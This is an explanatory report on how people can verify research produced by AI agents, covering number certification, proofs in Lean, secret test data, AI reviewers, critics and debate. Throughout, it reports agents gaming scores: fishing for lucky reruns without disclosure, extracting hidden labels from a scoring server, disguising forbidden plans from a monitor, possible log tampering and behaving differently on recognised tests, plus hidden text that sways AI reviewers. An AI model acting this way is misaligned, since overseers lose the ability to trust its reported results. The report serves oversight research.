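Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 of the submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents, including 14% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet GPT-6-Astra, acting as the judge, had found few integrity problems in Claude's papers. The official checklist had only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so the judge may have checked the headline figures and missed problems elsewhere. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of the numbers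 in Claude's papers to test it.

The program would probably have certified the 95% in the lie-detector paper. A script that loads the wrong file by mistake still saves its score under the intended label, perhaps "detection_rate_new_answers", which matches the sentence in the paper. If certification were also used as a reward, training could teach the agent, which writes both the sentence and the label, to make the two match whether or not the label was accurate. The 92% precision might then fall.

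### Reporting the best of many runs

A number can also come from the run the paper describes and still mislead, if the agent ran the experiment many times and chose the best result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a case from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train language models, and compared the results with a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen.

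Both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its paper mentioned the repeats only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's paper did not mention them.

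Picking the best of several runs can raise a method's score a lot through luck alone. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat its true average by about 1.5 points, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. When Owen and Bye left out the gains from repeated runs and allowed for the method's slower training, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

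Some systems make this selection by design. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both use an internal score to decide which experiment to pursue or report, and Luo and colleagues found that this score took test results into account. They reversed the test results of five versions of an experiment, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The share of trials in which the system chose that version rose from 0% to 49% for The AI Scientist v2 and from 1% to 10% for Agent Laboratory. Choosing by test results defeats the purpose of a test, which is to estimate performance on data that played no part in developing the method.

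The paper alone rarely reveals any of this, because it can leave out the other runs. Complete logs show it, and transcripts can also help explain why it happened. Even with Fable 5's comment about fishing, Owen and Bye could not tell whether the agents had meant to cheat or were confused or incoherent.

### What the records leave open

An agent can document an experiment accurately and completely even when the experiment doesn't answer the research question. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Their recurring failures included poor judgement about what counts as publishable research and unimaginative responses to flaws in their designs. In the lie-detector project, a reviewer could use the logs to confirm that the agent had tested the detector on new answers, but not to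 find out whether lies told on instruction resemble the lies the company is worried about.

Judging whether a conclusion or an argument holds up also takes more than matching a paper to its files. Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with only 69% of the scientists' criticisms about scientific quality or impact that the checklist covered. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. GPT-6-Astra had confidently rated the same discussion as substantive because it compared the method with several earlier ones.

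The records may also be incomplete. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions did not adequately provide the files or records the task required, such as a plan written before the experiments or a log for each run. This makes missing evidence hard to interpret. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not describe any of the six numbers they could not find as fabricated, because an agent might have calculated a number and never saved it.

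A record that looks complete may also have been tampered with. Luo and colleagues planted leaked data by editing a project's code and changing its logs to match, and an agent that can write to its own logs could do the same. They warn that their method may miss deliberate misuse, or faults that don't appear in the logs. A developer can make tampering harder by having separate software record every run somewhere the agent cannot edit, but must set this up before the research begins.

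Rerunning the experiments would expose many invented results even if the logs supported them, but it can be slow. In *Into the Unknown*, the AI judge took about 63 hours to grade all 135 submissions, 3% of the 1,943 hours the agents had spent producing them. Repeating all the experiments could take a large part of those 1,943 hours again.

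## Research that can be checked without trusting its author

A judge who reads an agent's logs still has to trust that the logs are accurate. With some results, anyone can test the result directly without that trust. How far such testing can replace trust depends partly on whether research is generally easier to check than to produce.

### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. He appeals to practical experience, saying that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. He offers little further argument, but *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives familiar examples. Sudoku puzzles take a long time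 to solve and moments to check, and a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, rejects this as a general rule. He believes most things in his house have avoidable flaws that he didn't notice when he bought them, so their makers had no reason to fix them. He expects research delegated to AI to have similar hidden flaws. In the comments, he gives the example of an app built partly by a contractor. The customer can see that the app runs, but not whether its code has security holes. He also describes a product that needs 100 workers to each do their part correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one connector may never learn whether that connector caused the failure.

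In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that obviously stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. A customer can avoid this by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop. That fails if a program looks certain to stop but doesn't, so the disagreement is largely about how often a capable AI would produce work that looks clearly right but is wrong.

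How reliable a check must be also depends on its purpose. By the threshold formula, a judge who catches half of all false papers can often remove the incentive to write them in training. But a company that relies on a particular lie detector needs the paper supporting it to be right. Wentworth argues in the same discussion that a single property can block outsourcing if safety depends on it and people can't easily verify it. Christiano's claim could be true even then, since checking research can be easier than producing it and still be too hard.

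Christiano's rule holds best where a test or a formal proof can settle the question. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment, formal methods or both. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he calls the rest conceptual research, which neither experiments nor formal methods help much to evaluate. Wentworth's objection is strongest for conceptual research, but it also applies to any experiment that measures only some of what matters.

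### A counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture shows how much harder it can be to find a result than to check it. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map scales volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the first.

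On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with Claude Fable, that breaks this rule. It turns (x, y, z) into (A, B, C), where:

- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first step in checking it is to calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. The second is to find two points that the map sends to the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term is zero except the z in A, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), A is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, B is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and C is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, which gives the same result. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both points.

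Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Arno van den Essen (2026) writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he had worked on the problem since 1985 and received the example by email within hours. He could not tell how anyone had found it, and later worked out an elementary route. Mathematicians did not need that explanation to confirm that the conjecture was false.

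A counterexample settles only the claim it contradicts. The conjecture remains open for two variables, and failing to find a counterexample there does not prove it. A judge needs a proof to confirm that something always holds.

### Machine-checked proofs

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, an author writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. Lean can also list every axiom a proof uses, which exposes assumptions the author hasn't justified.

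Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify proofs that nobody could read in full. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a formalization with 1,945,081 lines of Lean and calls line-by-line human inspection unrealistic. In July 2026, an internal Claude model settled an old question in geometry by finding that the six-dimensional sphere has what mathematicians call a complex structure. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says the result was accepted because Claude translated the entire proof into Lean.

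The kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Fermat's last theorem, for instance, is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that mistakenly allows zero and could then formally "disprove" the theorem, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ.

Researchers have found such mistakes in practice. In one formalization from the physics of gases, Lean accepted a statement that was true only because it referred to a class of functions that contained nothing but zero, and a human reviewer noticed the problem. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalize research in economics and computation, reports that the most common problem it has found is formal statements that don't match the papers. Sometimes the formal version assumes a claim that the paper is supposed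 to prove.

AI review doesn't reliably catch these errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own checks. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The project now recommends that people review every statement before an agent tries to prove it and treat repeated failure to prove a statement as a sign that it may be false.

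The lie-detector paper could contain the same kind of error. According to its theorem, every lie leaves a measurable trace in a network's activations. Lean would reject the invalid step in the proof. But if the agent defined a lie as a false answer whose activations differ measurably from those of an honest one, the theorem would be true by definition. Lean would then accept the proof, even though it would establish nothing about ordinary lies.

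People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. *Lean Atlas* (2026) introduces a tool that removes everything used only in the proof and leaves the definitions that could change the theorem's meaning. EconCSLib shows each formal statement beside the original, with an AI's translation of the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics. The AI translates without seeing the paper, so a mismatch between its translation and the original may reveal an error.

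Another approach is to prove that a definition behaves as it should. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked Alpöge's map in Isabelle and proved that the derivatives in their formal definition match the ordinary derivatives of calculus, so readers don't have to take that part of the definition on trust.

The written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that an AI may translate a wrong argument into a different, valid one, so Lean accepting the translation does not show that the written argument is correct. Authors can help by stating exactly what they checked. *A counterexample to the quantum Hedetniemi conjecture* (2026), whose central idea came from an AI, states that Lean checked the parts of one main theorem in general but their combination only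 for two particular values, and that some background results are taken from the literature without a formal proof.

### Testing on data the author never saw

Experimental results can rarely be proved, but a judge can test their predictions. In the lie-detector example, the company could collect 200 new lies and 200 new honest answers and store them where the agent can't reach them. The agent would then submit its finished detector, and the company would run it once on those answers.

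The detector would catch about 110 of the 200 lies, or 55%, and flag about 100 of the honest answers. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about seven percentage points either way. The company could therefore confidently reject the claimed 95% without knowing whether the agent had made up the figure, loaded the wrong file or reported its luckiest run.

The data must stay secret even if the agent can submit more than once. If the company returns an accuracy score after every submission, the agent can learn whether an answer was a lie by changing its verdict on that answer and seeing whether the score rises or falls. After 401 submissions, it would know the correct labels for all 400 answers and could get a perfect score with a useless detector.

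### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's agents used this trick in the April 2026 experiment described at the start. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the details. The strong model learned mainly to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using only the weaker model's labels. Each method's score from 0 to 1 was:

(method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

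Here the best achievable accuracy is what the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the best achievable accuracy were 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5.

The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. A remote server scored the agents' predictions, with no limit on submissions. The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

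- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model.
- On coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. They also ran the code against tests to get the answers.
- They trained with many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.
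- They changed individual predictions to extract the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of research. Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and recommends that people inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

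The researchers reserved different or harder mathematics and coding questions to check whether methods generalized, but the same patterns appeared in these questions and some of the shortcuts still worked. Held-out data catches a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was a more demanding test because both the model and the data were different, and the method showed no clear benefit there.

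The experiment also gives Christiano's view some support. Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. They expect solutions to become harder to understand and verify if developers reward only results, since agents might then produce methods that work but that people can't follow.

#### The August experiment

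Chen, Wen and Kirchner used stricter controls in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the later work on ten known faults. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, so agents couldn't succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

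The agents never saw the test questions and were not told that a further benchmark existed. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially.

The best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement. The lowest figure was for flattery and the highest was for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues tested selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke the faults, the trained models did better in almost every case.

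The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written about one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of ability.

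Claude Opus 4.8 fully reviewed every attempt that looked like cheating. Of the 39 confirmed cases, 26 involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method. However, Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

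### Planted tests with known answers

A developer can estimate how much a judge misses by planting tasks with known answers among the real ones. The system attempts them without knowing the answers, and the judge reviews the results as usual. The developer then checks the judge's verdicts against the known answers.

For the lie-detector project, the company could give the agent 100 research questions that its own staff have already answered but not published. Suppose 20 of the agent's papers reach false conclusions and the reviewer flags 12 of them. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but with only 20 false papers, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 200 false papers and 120 flagged, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The company could use the other 80 papers in the first trial to estimate the false alarm rate.

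A reviewer who catches all 60 false papers in a test could still miss up to about 5% of false papers overall. If a single missed error could be disastrous, the company would need a much larger test.

In planted tasks, the system makes the mistakes itself, so they are more likely to resemble those in its real work than the errors researchers chose to insert in the BMJ experiments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used this method in their experiment on misleading human judges, with questions and programs that had known answers.

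The estimate applies to real work only if the judge is about as likely to catch errors there as in the planted tasks. Suppose a judge catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 10% of wrong datasets. If slips make up 80% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, and wrong datasets make up the rest, the judge will catch 74% of the planted errors and 26% of the real ones. The developer could correct for this by measuring the detection rate for each kind of error, but would also need to know how common each kind is in real work.

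Difficulty can cause a similar bias. Planted tasks have known answers because somebody has solved them, but the most valuable research questions may be harder for both the system and its judge. Using recent, unpublished results reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. The recorded answers may also be wrong if the people who wrote them share the reviewer's blind spot, and the test will then count the reviewer's mistake as a success.

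The test also fails if the system can recognize it. A system that works more carefully on planted tasks, or cheats only on real ones, makes the judge look more reliable than it is. Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made their larger models more likely to notice they were being evaluated. Reviewers must not recognize the planted tasks either, since they might read the resulting papers more closely.

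Finally, training can change which errors the system makes, so the developer needs to repeat the test on the current system with new tasks. For example, three of the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to hide something than on models told to lie.

### A correct score and a wrong conclusion

Even an accurate score on secret data can fail to support the conclusion someone draws from it, as a small example from the August experiment shows. According to the abstract of the PDF version, the agents reduced faults "while preserving general capability". The researchers tested this with three benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop.

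Each benchmark had only a few hundred questions, so the test rejected a method only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but each drop passed the test on its own. If the methods had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some comparisons shared a starting model, so the true chance is higher, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the test rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

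More questions would fix that problem, because the researchers know what they want to measure. The lie detector's problem is harder to fix. The company has no correctly labelled collection of lies that a model told for its own reasons, so it cannot run the test it needs. Even if a new version really caught 95% of the lies in the company's secret data, with few false alarms, all of those would be lies a model was instructed to tell.

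## AI reviewers, AI critics and debate as aids to the judge

When a company cannot test a claim on secret data, somebody has to judge the work itself, and AI can help. An AI reviewer reads a paper and scores it. An AI critic lists possible flaws for a person to confirm. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do.

| | What the AI receives | What it produces | What the judge does | How it can fail |
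|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | A paper, sometimes with code and logs | Comments and a score | Accepts or rejects by the score | The score ignores flaws that the comments mention |
| AI critic | A paper or a program | A list of specific flaws | Checks each one | Invented flaws use up the judge's time, or the real flaw isn't listed |
| Debate | A question with competing answers | Arguments for each side | Picks the more convincing side | Neither side can locate the flaw |

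### AI reviewers that score papers

Some conferences already use AI reviewers on a large scale. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites the largest trial so far, in which the AAAI-26 conference added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

An earlier conference, Agents4Science, gave AI reviewers more power. It took place in October 2025 and presented papers written mainly by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the conference chose them. Three models scored each of 253 papers from 1 to 6, using instructions that the organisers had refined until the scores tracked human scores on older ICLR papers. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then used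 both kinds of review to accept 48 papers.

The three models applied very different standards. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.2. On the 79 papers that experts also read, GPT-5 differed from the expert by an average of 0.9 points and Gemini by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only positive results. The AI reviewers did catch some real problems, such as a paper whose abstract contradicted its body. Because the experts read only papers that the models had scored highly, the comparison cannot show how many good papers the models rejected.

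*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on papers with no research behind them. GPT-5 invented the data and results and presented them in ways meant to impress. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers without seeing any code or logs. To set acceptance thresholds, the researchers had the same models score 200 real ICLR submissions. The strict threshold matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Real papers scoring above the looser threshold had at least an even chance of being accepted by humans.

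Depending on the style of presentation, between 32% and 67% of the invented papers passed the strict threshold, and between 49% and 82% passed the looser one. The models therefore accepted invented papers at least as readily as the conference accepted real ones. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern for 31% to 52% of the papers, but these concerns often had no effect on the score. o3 still gave an acceptable score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had doubts about, and o4-mini did so for between 50% and 100%.

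Jiang and colleagues then asked the models directly whether papers were fabricated, using 50 real and 50 invented ones. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The best result came from o3 when it combined the question with an ordinary review, catching 82% of the invented papers but also flagging 45% of the real ones. Adding the question also raised the share of papers that passed the strict threshold from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences prevent a paper with an integrity concern from getting an acceptable score unless a senior reviewer overrides the concern.

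These were models from 2025, and they had little evidence to work with. Luo and colleagues' judge also did no better than chance until it had access to the logs and code.

#### Different models, different standards

Later benchmarks also found that a paper's score depends heavily on which model gives it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower. Most of the models overrated papers, especially weak ones. The study also found that text hidden in a poor paper could often get a model to rate it as acceptable.

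In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers read the same 150 papers. Four of them rated 80% to 99% of the papers as at least a weak accept, while the other two gave that rating to 7% to 17%. The acceptance rate at ICLR 2026 was 27.4%. The six also ranked the papers differently, and the correlation between any two rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer could correct for a reviewer's generosity by raising the threshold, but that would not change its ranking.

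A single model is much more consistent with itself. In a study published in October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Ten identical scores are a demanding standard, since a reviewer that departed from its usual score only once in 18 reviews would meet it for about 56% of papers. Voss nevertheless considers the result a basic failure. Across the models, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

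An AI reviewer can score papers consistently and still be wrong. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the two most consistent reviewers changed their rating between two readings of the same paper only 5% to 6% of the time, yet one was in the generous group and the other in the strict group. A new version of a model can also apply a different standard. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) warns against treating AI review scores as stable measurements of quality and recommends that anyone using them fix the model version and test the threshold. It also found that recent models can tell from the title alone who wrote a paper that has already been accepted or rejected, so tests on old papers may partly measure memory.

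#### Finding planted errors

AI reviewers look far better when judged by how many errors they find. In an October 2026 preprint, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the test papers from the BMJ trial. Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* reports that the models found 53% to 96% of the planted errors, compared with about 27% for the 607 human reviewers in the original trial. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 15 models.

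The BMJ papers are old enough for models to have seen them in training, so the researchers added randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these newer papers. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. All three models come from Anthropic, so the graders might have favoured Opus 5.5, although the fixed key limits how far they could. The detection rate also does not measure how often the models criticised parts of a paper that were sound.

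In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Some were subtle, such as a changed sign on a minor term in an equation, and others were blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Each model received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions on what to check and how.

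| Reviewer | Errors found in astrophysics, brief → detailed instructions | Errors found in machine learning, brief → detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 28.8% → 61.0% | 34.4% → 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |

With tools, Claude could run code and download the cited papers. Given the one-sentence request, it just read the paper and replied. Given the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the numbers in the astrophysics papers, but it never downloaded a cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues built their own reviewer, Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably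 because the models already knew the literature.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were clearly false more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are percentages of criticisms, so they don't measure how often a system raises a false alarm about a paper. Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 3% were clearly false. A judge who rejected every paper with a criticism would reject nearly all of these papers. Other AI models did most of the grading in this study, and a person checked the results for only one paper.

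#### Why the results differ

The poor results in *BadScientist* and the excellent ones in the medical study come from different tasks. The medical errors were visible in the text, for example a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, and the models only had to point them out. An invented dataset may leave no such sign. To score a paper, a model must also judge how much a flaw matters, which o3 and o4-mini did badly even when they noticed the flaw. The models in the medical study were also newer, and the table above shows that better instructions alone can raise detection by more than 30 percentage points.

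Given only the lie-detector paper, a current model would probably notice the missing false alarm rate but not the wrong file.

King and Worthington compared whole reviews instead of counting errors. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 papers for which a Harvard service had commissioned 134 reviews from well-paid experts. GPT-5.5 judged which reviews were better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did better on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is strong evidence that AI can give authors useful comments, but weaker evidence that it can detect false research, because a review can be accurate and helpful on many points and still miss the error that invalidates the paper.

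### Critics whose findings a person confirms

The judge may not need the AI's score. If an AI critic flags line 40 of a program for loading the wrong file, a person can check that line. Confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it, so a critic can help even if its overall judgement is poor.

OpenAI tested AI critics on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). To get training examples with known flaws, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing. Contractors then compared critiques of the same program, and OpenAI used their choices to train a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

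CriticGPT also invented bugs. The researchers could adjust how much it wrote, and longer critiques listed more real bugs and more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

How many flaws an AI critic should list depends on how much time the judge has. Suppose a paper has one serious flaw and the judge has an hour, enough to check ten alleged flaws at six minutes each. If a critic lists five flaws and includes the serious one 60% of the time, the judge can check all five and will find it 60% of the time. If another critic lists 20 and includes the serious one 80% of the time, a judge who checks ten at random will find it only 40% of the time. The longer list would help only if the critic put its most important findings first or the judge had more time.

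Current AI critics are accurate enough that the errors they report are worth checking. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, or 83%. Most were minor. All of these papers had already passed human review, so the reviewers had either missed the errors or not mentioned them. PulseAugur's *AI reviewers outperform humans on Nature paper critiques but have limitations* describes a comparison in which 45 scientists assessed more than 2,900 criticisms of papers in Nature journals. The AI reviewers were better than the best human reviewers at making correct, significant and well-supported criticisms, but they lacked specialised knowledge and made too much of minor points.

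A judge can save time by running mathematical criticisms through algebra software before considering them, since so many of those in Zubeldia and colleagues' study were false. Developers can also discourage a critic from inventing flaws by including sound work in its training, as Rosu and Wang did with their auditor.

Critics are most useful when a flaw is in one place. McAleese and colleagues focused on errors a critic could point to in one spot, but they note that real errors can be spread across many parts of an answer. Some flaws are also hard to confirm even when the critic states them clearly. If a critic objected that the lie detector had been tested only on instructed lies, the company might not know whether that was serious enough to reject the detector.

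### Why one exposed flaw can settle a debate

When a judge cannot tell whether an objection is right, the author can answer it and the critic can reply. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei developed this idea into a training method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). It works as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive a question and give different answers.
2. They take turns to argue for their own answer and attack specific claims in the other's argument.
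3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose a long argument rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for four levels. The argument then has 11,110 supporting claims, far more than a judge can check. But if the conclusion is false because one claim at the bottom is false, the opponent can lead the judge to that claim by disputing one of the first ten claims, then one of the ten beneath it, and so on. The judge sees only 40 claims and has to decide only the last one disputed.

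In a debate about the lie-detector paper, the opponent could dispute the claim that the 95% comes from new answers, then the claim that the test script loaded them. Even a judge who knows little about neural networks could then decide the debate by opening the script and reading a file name.

Irving and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically. A judge who can check only short proofs from one untrusted source can settle questions in a class called NP. With two opposing debaters who play perfectly, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that can be solved with limited memory but may take an enormous amount of time. The proof relies on the debaters having unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

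#### Experiments with debate

The early experiments tested whether debate helps judges who lack information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% with no help.

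Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive models tend to be less accurate, but their models faced no opponent. In a debate, the side with the true answer also becomes more persuasive, and it has better quotations to choose from.

These judges may have benefited only because the debaters told them parts of the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) therefore added mathematics, coding and logic questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but on the questions without hidden information it did not consistently beat letting the weak AI judge answer alone.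 Judging research is probably more like those questions, because a company can usually show its judge everything and the hard part is understanding it.

Later experiments gave debate qualified support. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that people who already held strong views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Debate also helped people whose views had led them to the wrong answer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimated that weaker systems could successfully oversee a much stronger one 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games. The estimates were lower when the system being overseen was stronger still.

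A 2026 experiment suggests that discussion helps little when nobody has a reason to disagree. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) had up to eight AI reviewers take 1,404 papers through a full conference review process, including author replies and discussion among reviewers. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer to one another but no closer to human ratings. Debate gives one side a reason to disagree by rewarding it for finding faults, but that side must still be able to find them.

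### Arguments in which neither side can find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious difficulty for debate in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error.

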